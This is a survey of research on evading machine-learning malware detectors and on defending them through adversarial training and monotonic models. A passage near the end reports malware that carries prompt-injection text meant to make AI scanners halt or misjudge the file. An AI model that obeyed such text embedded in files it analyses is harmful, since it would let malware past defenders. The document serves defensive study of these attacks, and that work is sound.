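Suciu and colleagues found that files which had fooled one copy of MalConv almost never fooled another copy with the same design but different training data. They tested files in both directions between a copy trained on EMBER and one trained on 12.5 million files, and at most 2 of 400 got through in any test. However, they made the files with one-step calculations and left stronger methods for later work.

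Salman and colleagues compared MalConv with two very different detectors. One was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, trained on the EMBER features that do not depend on headers. The other used a similarity hash, a short code that stays partly the same when only part of a file changes. The researchers altered malicious files to fool one detector at a time and measured the detection rates of all three before and after.

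| Detector that the changes were meant to fool | MalConv | Random forest | Similarity hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 80% → 38% | 77% → 74% | 100% → 97% |
| Random forest | 84% → 84% | 60% → 46% | 100% → 96% |
| Similarity hash | 81% → 81% | 85% → 75% | 100% → 17% |

In each row, the intended target lost the most, and no other detector lost more than ten percentage points. The starting rates differ between rows because the software could process only some of the files for each target. For the random forest, it could process about a third of the malicious files. The hash detector's 100% is less impressive than it looks because its database already contained the original of every test file, so it only had to recognise altered copies of known malware.

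Salman and colleagues also submitted 606 of the malicious files to VirusTotal before and after the changes. The share of antivirus products that flagged them fell markedly, whichever detector the changes had targeted. At least half of the products still flagged most of the files. Changes made to evade one research model can therefore also reduce detection by commercial products that the researchers never examined.

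Other experiments show that whether changes made to fool one detector also fool another depends on which detector they were made for and on the method used. In the 2020 tests by Demetrio and colleagues, which used 104 malicious files, some changes made for one byte-based network also lowered the detection rates of others. None of them affected a set of boosted trees using EMBER features, because bytes determine only a small part of those features. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) reports the reverse test, in which files were altered to fool boosted trees. The most successful method fooled the trees 76% of the time and MalConv 60%. Two weaker methods fooled the trees 54% and 37% of the time, but MalConv only 11% and 8%.

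A defender can therefore expect some benefit from a secret model that differs from the public ones, but cannot count on a fixed amount. Low transfer also does not show that the detector resists an attacker who can submit files to it and see its outputs.

### Raw bytes or architecture?

MalConv's failures do not prove that every detector that reads bytes would fail in the same way. Coull and Gardner's network preserves some information about position, because each layer combines neighbouring results from the layer below. When they examined its response to six files from three ransomware attacks, they found features that an expert might have chosen, such as an invalid checksum, the absence of a digital signature and the names of particular imports. The network had also learned to detect a block of data that only Microsoft's linker adds, which is informative because a fair amount of malware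 is built with other tools. Coull and Gardner suggest that a deeper network may learn more robust features than MalConv's single layer.

Six files are a small basis for that suggestion, and the attributions came from a variant of SHAP, which has its own problems. According to *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026), SHAP can test a feature-based model on combinations of values that no real PE file would have. Features that make sense to an expert can also be easy to change.

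In direct attacks in 2020, Demetrio and colleagues found that appending bytes, which worked well on MalConv, had little effect on the deeper network. Much of this resistance came from the network reading only the first 100 kilobytes of a file. Most of the added bytes fell outside that window, and the network would also miss any malicious content there. Moving existing content to new positions did evade the network, while altering only about 2% of its input. The researchers think it had learned to rely on certain header values and section names being in particular places. This reliance on position was part of its vulnerability, whereas MalConv was vulnerable because it ignored position.

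Choosing features by hand does not remove the problem either. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) notes that many of the properties experts extract from PE files reflect the compiler, the build tools or the packing method (how the program was compressed or encrypted), and have little to do with what the program does. The boosted trees that withstood the transferred files in 2020 were vulnerable to a different attack. Demetrio and colleagues cite earlier work in which content from harmless programs reduced the trees' detection rate to below 20%.

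Designers are still trying new architectures on raw bytes. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The best reason so far to doubt that raw bytes are the whole problem is a 2026 benchmark by Ponte and colleagues. On its robustness scale from 0 to 1, MalConv scored 0.18, BBDNN 0.79, and boosted trees on EMBER features 0.80. BBDNN did so without expert-chosen features, though its 100-kilobyte window may again account for part of its score.

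## Do real attackers adapt their files to learned detectors?

Researchers who had access to MalConv and an incentive to publish carried out the attacks on it. Kolosnjaji and colleagues assume that criminals are motivated too. This could mean only that malware authors keep changing their files until security products stop flagging them, or it could mean that they tailor the changes to evade a particular learned model. The first reading is much better supported.

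### What an attacker gains and pays

Malware authors can send one program to thousands of victims, and every copy of an antivirus product with the same version of its detector gives the same verdict on it. Work spent on getting one file past one product therefore pays off on every computer that the product protects. Suppose that adapting a file costs *C*, that the attacker has *N* targets, and that each infection brings in *g* on average. Adapting the file is worthwhile when

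*N* *g* (*q*′ − *q*) > *C*,

where *q* and *q*′ are the shares of targets on which the file gets past the defences before and after the change. To take invented figures, raising that share from 20% to 50% across 10,000 targets worth $5 each brings in an extra $15,000. With a single such target the gain is $1.50. A state-backed group may have only one target, but that target can be valuable enough to justify a lot of work.

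Attackers can also check a file against real antivirus products before they release it. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized a testing site called AVCheck and three related sites, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that Dutch police called AVCheck one of the services criminals used most widely for this purpose. Uren (2025) notes in a security newsletter that it had run for over a decade and covered the major antivirus engines. Alongside testing, the seized sites sold "crypting", which the US Justice Department, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), defines as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect.

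Someone who repeatedly alters a file and checks whether it is detected is carrying out the strictest form of black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the detector's verdicts. The process is the same whether a signature or a learned model produces the verdict. BlackBerry (2019), which owned the antivirus maker Cylance and so had a product to sell, wrote that security vendors had almost universally adopted machine learning. If that is even roughly right, criminals who test against the major products have been testing against learned detectors for years. This is an inference, since the accounts of the seizures do not mention learned models.

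The main obstacle to adapting files is probably the labour involved. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a comment by Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos. Berlin thinks most of the work lies in building a tool whose output is varied and carries no obvious mark that defenders could learn to recognise, rather than in calculating a manipulated sample. The benefit is also temporary. Several antivirus products later caught each of the EMBER2024 files that all of them had at first missed, so a malware author who wants to stay undetected has to keep adapting files.

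### Packing and changes aimed at a model

Malware authors conceal most files for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Packing compresses or encrypts a program's contents and adds a small routine that restores them in memory when the program runs. The program behaves as before, but its bytes on disk change, so a signature written for the original bytes no longer matches. Malware authors were packing files long before antivirus companies trained models on them. Honest publishers also pack their programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, so a packed file is not evidence of malice or of an attack on a learned detector.

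*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that malware authors have no reason to study or attack the model itself, because ready-made packing gets malware past all modern antivirus systems with little effort. That must be an overstatement, because if packing always worked, malware authors would not have needed services like AVCheck to test whether their packed files were detected.

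Packing still matters for learned detectors because it hides code and imports from any static detector. It preserves a program's function but can replace nearly all of its contents, far more than the change budget of the 2018 experiment allowed. A detector could withstand every change within that budget and still fail against packing, the most common kind of concealment.

Harmless-looking content added to a malicious file would suggest that the attacker had a learned model in mind. Adding it does nothing against a signature, because the bytes that the signature matches are still there, but it can help against a model that counts some patterns as evidence of harmlessness. The attacker may also have added it to waste a human analyst's time.

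### The case that real attackers guess

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, makes the fullest case against the stronger reading of the premise. Several of them worked at Meta, Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence. The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar where participants from companies kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The gradients in the title, which white-box attacks calculate, show how much the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input.

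The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for fraudulent web pages. In July 2022, the detector's classifications of about 9,000 pages were so uncertain that experts had to review them. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the others, they found simple, decades-old tricks that still worked.

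A 2021 contest gave Apruzzese and colleagues some evidence about the effort an attack takes. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team and the third-placed team both relied on their knowledge of the subject. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries, as researchers usually do, therefore misses the time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning from four leading security conferences, and only three gave any cost in money.

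Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the observation that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews documented cases of evasion, some by real attackers and some by security testers, and finds that these cases tend to begin with unlimited query access to the system.

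That last finding is a reason to be cautious about applying the rest to malware. Intrusion detectors are not built for outsiders to query, and Facebook's spam filter, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' examples, does not respond immediately. But anyone can install an antivirus product and test files against it, and AVCheck let users test files against many products at once. Malware authors therefore have plenty of feedback, while the phishing and spam cases show what attackers do when it is scarce.

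The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a missed file raises no alarm, and an investigator who does find one has no record of how its author chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", a much more cautious claim than their paper's title.

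### When rare attacks justify a robust model

A sceptic need not claim that attacks never happen, only that they are too rare to justify the cost of preventing them. Raff, Benaroch and Farris put this into a formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of all predictions that involve an attack. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is wrong about attacked inputs only as often as about others. Leaving training costs aside, the robust model is then cheaper if

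*c*ₐ *p* (*A* − *z*) > *c*ₙ (1 − *p*) *z*.

The left side is the harm avoided because some attacks now fail, and the right side is the harm from extra mistakes on everything else. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the condition reduces to *z* < *Ap*. A model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks in 1% of its predictions would meet this condition if it lost less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

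In malware detection, *p* is very small because most files are harmless. Suppose the ordinary model is 99% accurate in the earlier example of a company that scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones a day. Even if attackers had adapted every malicious file, *p* would be only 0.1%. If a successful attack cost the same as an ordinary mistake, the robust model could then lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If it cost 100 times as much, which is plausible for ransomware, the limit would rise to about 9 points.

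The answer depends mostly on how costs compare, and the formula is too crude to settle it. If all 9 points were false alarms, the company would have 90,000 more of them each day, far more than its staff could review. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but attackers are likely to attack more often if attacks keep succeeding.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris recommend against robust models for most companies, but their argument depends on attackers having little access to the model. They make an exception for models that a company ships to its users, such as those in antivirus software, because a motivated attacker can take the product apart and study it.

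### Cheap methods that work

Kolosnjaji and colleagues' argument requires attackers to find patterns that are easy to change, which they can do by guessing. The evidence that attackers prefer simple methods is therefore consistent with this premise. If decades-old tricks still get past a modern detector, ordinary training has failed to handle even the easiest changes, and a designer has more reason to require resistance to those changes before release. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

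Simple methods have also worked on program files. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, records that researchers found simple changes that made a commercial antivirus product based on a neural network misclassify most of the known malware they tested. The notice rates the effort required as low and does not mention any criminal use. Cylance released a patch three days after learning of the problem, but CERT Coordination Center could not tell whether it covered all similar methods. BlackBerry expected people to keep looking for weaknesses in such models. Raff, Benaroch and Farris doubt robust machine learning in general but call it "one of the only viable options" in this case.

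A sceptic can still object that making a detector resist one kind of change, such as added content, will prevent few infections while an easier one, such as packing, still works. Raff, Benaroch and Farris expect that as companies improve their ordinary security and the accuracy of their models, attacks on the model will eventually become the easiest route, though they do not say when. They therefore want robustness included in long-term plans at least.

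The objection is a good one, but it is about which changes a requirement should cover first. Designers have reason to start with the easy changes that attackers already use and leave elaborate, calculated ones until later. Retraining also has a role, since it is the natural remedy for unfamiliar inputs like most of the phishing pages.

### Malware that uses AI

Language models could reduce the work of adapting malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite the script's own code. Google thinks the aim was probably to evade signatures, as packing does, and does not mention learned detectors as a target. The script was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's computer.

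The same report lists five kinds of malware with AI components. Google had seen three in real operations and classed the other two, PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock, as experimental. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* explains that the school's own researchers built PromptLock as a proof of concept, and that the security company ESET at first mistook it for an active threat. Samples in public collections are therefore poor evidence of what criminals do.

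Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, a program that gets part of its code from Gemini while running. A single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples, and Google suspects that this person or group was testing what antivirus products would catch. If so, this is a direct example of someone altering a file and checking whether it was detected, though Google judged the project to be at the proof-of-concept stage.

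The May 2026 edition reports two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contained a lot of inactive code, apparently written by a language model to disguise the malware's purpose. This code resembles the harmless-looking additions that fooled MalConv. But Google describes its purpose only as general concealment and reports no measurements of its effect on any detector, so it is weak evidence that the attackers were trying to evade a learned model.

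AI-enabled malware was still rare on real computers in the summer of 2026. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) analysed 405 samples for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They ranged from malware that merely borrowed the name of an AI product to programs in which a model chose the next action. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection. The rest, about 97%, existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated systems that analysts use to run suspicious files. The company's products blocked every sample that attackers tried to deliver to a customer. McBroom concludes that existing methods still detect this malware because AI changes how people write the code, not how it runs.

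These are one vendor's figures about its own customers, and the collection could include only malware that someone had already recognised as AI-linked. The figures also measure how often malware uses AI, not how often authors adapt malware to a learned detector, which they can do without AI. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that AI had already produced a flood of evasive malware. They may soon be out of date, because Google's November 2026 edition reports that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous systems of several AI agents, which could take over more of the labour that Berlin identified as the main expense.

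### Text aimed at AI analysis

Attackers have begun to put text in their malware to disrupt analysis by language models, which some security teams now use to read the text or code of suspicious files and help judge them. The added text has no effect when the program runs, so its only purpose is to influence whoever or whatever reads the file. This is the clearest sign that attackers think about learned models, though language models are a different kind of model from learned malware detectors.

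ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used in an attack on a Ukrainian target. The script contained text intended to make an AI scanner stop before reaching the malicious part. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The text is good evidence of intent, but it does not show that any scanner stopped.

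*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco's research group Talos, gives a broader count of 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first known example appeared in a simple script, and at least four other attackers later copied its text word for word into nine unrelated scripts. Copying takes almost no effort, so it is hard to tell how strongly these attackers were motivated, but it shows that an easily copied idea can spread among attackers before anyone has demonstrated that it works reliably.

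In Talos's tests, the best of these techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Those tests covered particular AI tools, and the success rate in real attacks is unknown. The text only works if it is readable, so defenders can search for it. Fetterman distinguishes the practice from packing, which interferes with analysis of the program itself. It also differs from attacks on detectors like MalConv or boosted trees, because those detectors do not follow instructions written in a file.

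### How far the premise holds

Attackers change their files to avoid detection and check the results against real products. This is about as well established as anything in this field. At least one service that runs such tests has stayed in business for over a decade, so it must have customers. Many of the products tested contain learned models, so some of the files that pass are very probably adapted to those models in effect, whether or not the attackers intended it.

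There is no comparable evidence that criminals calculate changes to their files to evade a particular malware model, as Kolosnjaji and colleagues did with MalConv. The 2019 case shows only that a commercial product gave attackers the opportunity, and the text aimed at AI analysis shows only that some attackers will target a learned system when it takes just a line or two. Records from seized testing services could provide better evidence, since they might show how customers changed their files between checks.

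The weaker reading is enough to support the 2018 argument. An attacker who can test files without limit and keep whatever passes will eventually find a detector's easily exploited weaknesses, even without understanding the model. The argument would be in doubt only if attackers didn't care about verdicts, but they have been paying to learn them in advance.

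## Is it enough to train the detector on manipulated files?

In adversarial training, a designer looks for a detector's easily exploited weaknesses before attackers do and trains the detector on the altered files that expose them. It is the most developed way to supply proper training examples, the first route that Kolosnjaji and colleagues named in 2018.

### A search inside the training

Ordinary training adjusts a model to files as somebody collected them. Adversarial training also adjusts it to the most damaging altered version of each file. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, express the goal as

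minimise over θ: Σ [λ · max *L*(*f*(*x*′, θ), *y*) + (1 − λ) · *L*(*f*(*x*, θ), *y*)],

where the maximum runs over all *x*′ in *P*(*x*). The sum covers the training files *x* and their correct labels *y*. The detector is *f*, θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, and *L* measures the error. *P*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the threat model allows.

The inner step, the maximum, searches for the version on which the current detector errs most. The outer step, the minimum, changes θ to reduce the error on that version and on the original. The constant λ, usually 0.5, sets the balance between the two errors. Every change to θ can create new weak points, so the search has to start again, and training alternates between the two steps thousands of times.

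The inner step almost never finds the worst possible version of a file, so a low error at the end of training doesn't prove that no damaging version exists.

The search is fairly easy with images. It calculates how the error responds to each pixel and shifts all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, and the result is still a picture. Bytes are harder because MalConv turns each one into eight numbers, and a small change to those numbers usually gives values that match no byte. The altered program must also still work, so the search has to build each candidate from changes known not to break it. The search took Lucas and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few hours per file.

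### Altering features instead of files

Early work avoided this difficulty by altering the detector's description of a file rather than the file itself. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) described each Windows program with 22,761 ones and zeros, each indicating whether the program calls a particular library function. Their search could only change zeros to ones, because adding a function should leave the program working, while removing one might break it. They altered only the malicious examples, because people who write harmless programs don't want them flagged.

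A program with *k* ones has 2^(22,761 − *k*) allowed versions, too many to try. Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared four gradient-guided shortcuts. Two treat the features as continuous, move in small steps and then round to zero or one, one with a fixed cut-off and the other with a random one. The other two switch on features directly, either several at a time or one at a time. They trained one network with each method and tested each network against all four methods and an older one from other researchers.

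| Search used in training | Malware missed under the same search | Malware missed under the worst other search |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 5.9% | 35.0% |
| Several features per step | 7.6% | 68.4% |
| One feature per step | 7.9% | 99.5% |

All the searches could make the same changes, so the failures in the last column come from how they searched. A search that keeps finding similar manipulated files leaves the network untrained on the rest of the allowed set. Random rounding did best, and it also gave the network about four times as many distinct malicious examples as ordinary training. The false alarm rate rose from 8.2% to 11.8%, and both rates are far too high for a real product.

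*Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for training on features. The argument follows Pierazzi and colleagues' first theorem, under which a detector that resists every permitted feature change also resists every attack with a real file. Also searching feature descriptions that no real file could have therefore does not harm security.

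Training on altered features protects a detector from manipulated files only if the allowed changes include everything a real file can produce and the detector still recognises malware after those changes. Training doesn't guarantee either condition. Doan and colleagues capped the change to each of 2,381 EMBER features, but an attacker who adds a megabyte to a file has no such limit. Their best network for a dataset of 20 million files recognised 95.5% of unaltered malware, but detection fell to 90.5% at a cap of 0.05, 62.9% at 0.1 and 23.1% at 0.3.

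The detector must also resist every allowed change, but it was trained only on the changes that the search found. Testing it with a weak attack can easily make it look more robust than it is. At the 0.3 cap, one of Doan and colleagues' networks still recognised 92% of malware when the attack took a single step, but only 31% when it took many.

They also tested real files. Their network, which averages the verdicts of several versions of itself, detected 99.9% of 7,137 viruses padded with constant bytes and 99.9% of 1,001 manipulated files that other researchers had released. An ordinary network of the same type detected 69.5% of the padded viruses and 74.9% of the manipulated files. The gains are large, but nobody had made the files to fool this particular network, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who can test against it.

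### Training MalConv on working files

Lucas and colleagues were the first to adversarially train detectors that read raw bytes on altered programs that still worked. They altered the programs in three ways: replacing instructions in place with equivalent ones, moving blocks of code elsewhere in the file, and appending bytes at the end. Their dataset contained 278,316 Windows files, about half of them malicious. They started from a MalConv model that detected 96.1% of malware at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Each training step used four ordinary files and four altered ones.

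Computing time was the main obstacle. With the earlier software, one pass through the data with in-place rewriting would have taken about 31 years. The researchers limited each search to ten rounds, fixed slow code and spread the work over more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers. A pass then took one to ten days.

They tested each network in a white-box setting on 100 malicious files that were not in its training data, giving the attack up to 200 rounds per file. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a 2024 follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, collects the results for the most robust network of each type and estimates the computing time without parallel processing. The three middle columns of the table give the share of test files that got past the detector. Attacks that moved code or appended bytes could increase the file's size by 5%.

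| Changes used in training | In-place rewriting | Moved code | Appended bytes | Detection rate on ordinary files | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| In-place rewriting | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |

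Adversarial training works against the changes it includes. The network is still MalConv, with the same filters and the same maximum over the whole file, so much of the weakness that Kolosnjaji and colleagues found came from its training. However, an attacker who appends bytes still gets a third of files past the network trained on all three changes.

That network's detection rate for ordinary malware is also about five percentage points lower at the same false alarm rate. The company that receives 1,000 malicious files a day would therefore miss about 50 more each day, whether or not anyone attacks the model.

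Adding randomly altered files to the training data doesn't help as much as searching for changes that mislead the current model. When Lucas and colleagues trained on code moved at random, the success rate of moved-code attacks, averaged over three change budgets, fell only from 90% to 78%. It fell to 13% when they trained on changes chosen to mislead the model.

Protection did extend to stronger versions of the same change. Networks trained with at most ten rounds of search resisted attacks of up to 200 rounds, and training on files that had grown by 1% helped against growth of 5%. But when the researchers trained on larger changes, with appended content of up to 5%, the detection rate on ordinary files fell to 17%.

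Training on one kind of change gave mixed protection against others. Training on moved code gave some protection against appended bytes, but training on in-place rewriting gave almost none. Lucas and colleagues also used a black-box method to test the network trained on all three kinds of change against a separate collection of changes, such as renaming and adding sections. It classified 49% of the altered files correctly, compared with 23% for the original MalConv. Gibert and Manya summarise the 2023 findings by saying that adversarial training fails against unknown attacks. That is a little harsh, since the share of correct verdicts doubled, but the network still misclassified about half of the files.

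### Cheaper training on broken files

The inner step is slow mainly because it has to keep every program working. Lucas and colleagues dropped that requirement in 2024. Their method picks one to five blocks of influential bytes and overwrites them with values that mislead the current model, even though the resulting file probably won't run. It also blanks out random parts of the input during training so that the network can't depend on a few bytes. It alters only one file in each batch instead of half the batch.

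The best network from this method let through 10% of files altered by in-place rewriting, 16% of those with moved code and 17% of those with appended bytes. It detected 96% of ordinary malware, the same share as the original network. Training it took about 11 days, compared with 173 for the network trained on all three kinds of working files.

Manipulated files that no longer run are still useful for training because MalConv can learn from them to give less weight to a small stretch of misleading content.

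The result is probably somewhat better than it would be on fresh files, because the researchers trained 375 networks with different settings, attacked all of them, and reported the one that did best on the same 100 test files. The tests also covered only the three kinds of change from 2023.

*How to Train your Antivirus* recommends training on the full range of changes that are possible in real programs, and perhaps only on those. It warns that training against one kind of attack can make a model weaker against others. Its experiments tested part of a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did while running, not a static detector. The paper used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, to find changes to these reports that a real program could cause. Attack success fell from about 100% to about 0% after several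 rounds of attack and retraining, but only for a defined set of changes.

### When the attacker has something new

The clearest test of a defined set of changes comes from Android. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) also used reinforcement learning to harden seven detectors, allowing only the addition of code fragments taken from harmless apps. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacking agent against the current detector, then retrained the detector on every successful alteration the agent had found during training. They knew in advance how each fragment would affect the features, so they could calculate the result without rebuilding every app.

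With full access to the hardened detectors, the attacking agent succeeded on 9.9% of malicious apps on average. An attack that picks the most effective fragment at each step succeeded on 16.3%. Detectors hardened with this second attack did much worse. The same attack succeeded against them on 35.6% of apps, and the agent succeeded on 62.4%. As in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' experiment, a more varied search gave broader protection.

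McFadden and colleagues then repeated the hardening with only half of the fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time. They gave the attacker the other half in stages, and its success rate rose to 91.3% with the full set.

The new fragments were also code from harmless apps, added in the same way as before, and the defender had already trained against thousands of similar alterations. The detectors had evidently learned to resist particular fragments but not to disregard added harmless code in general. This result is worse than the partial protection that Lucas and colleagues found on Windows, though their test of unfamiliar changes used a black-box attack, which was probably easier to resist. The two studies also used different detectors, so the 91.3% may not apply to MalConv.

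Hardening also affected ordinary performance. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing. Over three years the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, but by then concept drift had made both perform poorly.

When McFadden and colleagues retrained the hardened detectors every month on newly labelled apps alone, average attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding fresh manipulated samples to each update kept it at 0.6%, with almost no loss in ordinary performance. The attacking agents were not trained further during the three-year test, so 0.6% is a best case. Ordinary updates can evidently undo much of the hardening, so a company that relies on adversarial training has to repeat it whenever it updates the model.

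### Which requirements this can meet

Suppose a requirement allowed at most 20% of malicious files to get past the detector under the three changes that Lucas and colleagues tested, with file growth of at most 5% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Their best 2024 network would pass, but their 2023 network trained on all three changes would fail, narrowly on moved code and clearly on appended bytes. Adversarial training can therefore satisfy a requirement that lists the changes, limits their size and allows a measured failure rate.

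Training on manipulated files can't satisfy the stricter definition from Gimenez and colleagues, under which no allowed change may clear a flagged file. The results measure only how often particular searches found such a change, and a better search may find more. A monotonic detector, by contrast, is built so that one class of feature changes can never clear a flagged file.

Against changes that the designer did not include, adversarial training gives anything from useful protection to almost none, and only testing can show which. Packing is an obvious example of such a change, since Lucas and colleagues altered only unpacked files. Adversarial training is still worthwhile, because real attackers tend to reuse simple methods that a designer can list. But it mostly protects against manipulations that the designer thought of and the search explored well.

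## Can a detector be built so that added content never helps the attacker?

Designers can block additions as a whole class by using a monotonic detector, whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature value rises. Unlike adversarial training, this does not require them to list each addition. If added content can only raise feature values, no amount of it can make the detector clear a flagged file. The protection depends on that condition, and it usually reduces ordinary detection somewhat.

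### Adding is cheap, removing is costly

A malware author can add an unused import far more easily than remove a used one, because removing it normally means finding another way to do the same job. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write most of the files on a disk, so its author cannot simply drop those operations. Nobody gains from having a harmless program flagged, so a defender can concentrate on changes that lower a malicious program's score.

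Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector around this asymmetry. For each of 13 feature groups from earlier work, they asked which changes an attacker could make easily without risk of breaking the malware. They kept features that are easy to change in only one direction and dropped those that are easy to change in both.

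| Feature | Cheap change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Imported functions | Adding | Kept |
| File and registry operations | Adding | Kept |
| Signature from a trusted publisher | Removing | Kept, in reverse |
| Packing | Starting to pack | Kept as one yes-or-no feature |
| Header metadata, section entropy | Either direction | Dropped |
| Network addresses contacted | Either direction | Dropped |

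Some of these features come from running the file in a sandbox, so the detector was not purely static. Several needed reworking first. The signature feature equals 1 when a trusted publisher's signature is missing, so that stripping a signature raises the value. The earlier system had a separate feature for each packing tool, and switching tools would have lowered one value while raising another. Incer and colleagues replaced these with a single feature for any packing. They assume that an attacker who already packs a file has a reason to keep doing so.

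### A score that additions cannot lower

The notation *x* ≤ *x*′ means that every feature value in *x*′ is at least as high as in *x*. A detector *f* is monotonic if *x* ≤ *x*′ always implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′).

Suppose a detector has two yes-or-no features. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the program calls functions that encrypt files, and *x*₂ be 1 if it contains text common in office software. Ordinary training might produce the score 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, with a threshold of 2. An attacker could then add office text to a program that encrypts files, lowering its score from 3 to 1 and avoiding detection. A monotonic version cannot have a negative weight, so training pushes the second weight to zero. The score becomes 3*x*₁, and the program still scores 3 after the text is added.

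| File | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ransomware with added text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless backup program | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmless text editor | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The added text gets the ransomware cleared under the ordinary score but has no effect under the monotonic one. However, the monotonic detector also flags the backup program, which the ordinary detector correctly cleared using the same rule that the attacker exploited. The monotonic detector cannot distinguish the second file from the third, so it must flag both or clear both.

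Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) point out in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* that signs of harmlessness still help during training to set the threshold for how much evidence of malice the detector needs, but they don't affect the verdict for a new file.

The same principle works for more complicated models. In a neural network, the training software can reset any negative weight to zero after each step. For boosted trees, Incer and colleagues used existing software that limits the values each branch may give, so that the branch for a higher feature value never gives a lower score.

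### When adding content lowers a feature

Added content can still help an attacker evade a monotonic model if it reduces one of the model's inputs. Suppose 30% of the bytes in a file have one value, and the detector treats a high share of that value as suspicious. An attacker who doubles the file's length with other bytes cuts the share to 15%, so the detector may lower its score even though all the suspicious bytes remain. If the detector used a count of those bytes instead, the added bytes would not change it.

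Gimenez and colleagues warn against histograms for this reason and give the byte statistics in the EMBER features as an example. Averages have the same weakness, since a large amount of bland content pulls an average down. To protect against additions, a designer therefore has to check how each feature responds to them as well as constrain the model.

### The first results and their cost

Incer and colleagues tested their detector on 1.1 million files that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, they trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. Ordinary boosted trees with all the features detected 74.6% of malware on average, and monotonic trees with the reduced set detected 61.9%, both at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The company that receives 1,000 malicious files a day would miss about 127 more of them each day with the monotonic trees. Incer and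 colleagues call this difference the cost of security, but the comparison does not show how much of it came from dropping features and how much from the monotonic constraint.

Fleshman and colleagues applied non-negative weights to MalConv and to an older kind of model that looks for short byte sequences. They trained on two million files and tested on 80,000. They let a white-box attacker add unlimited content in an unused section.

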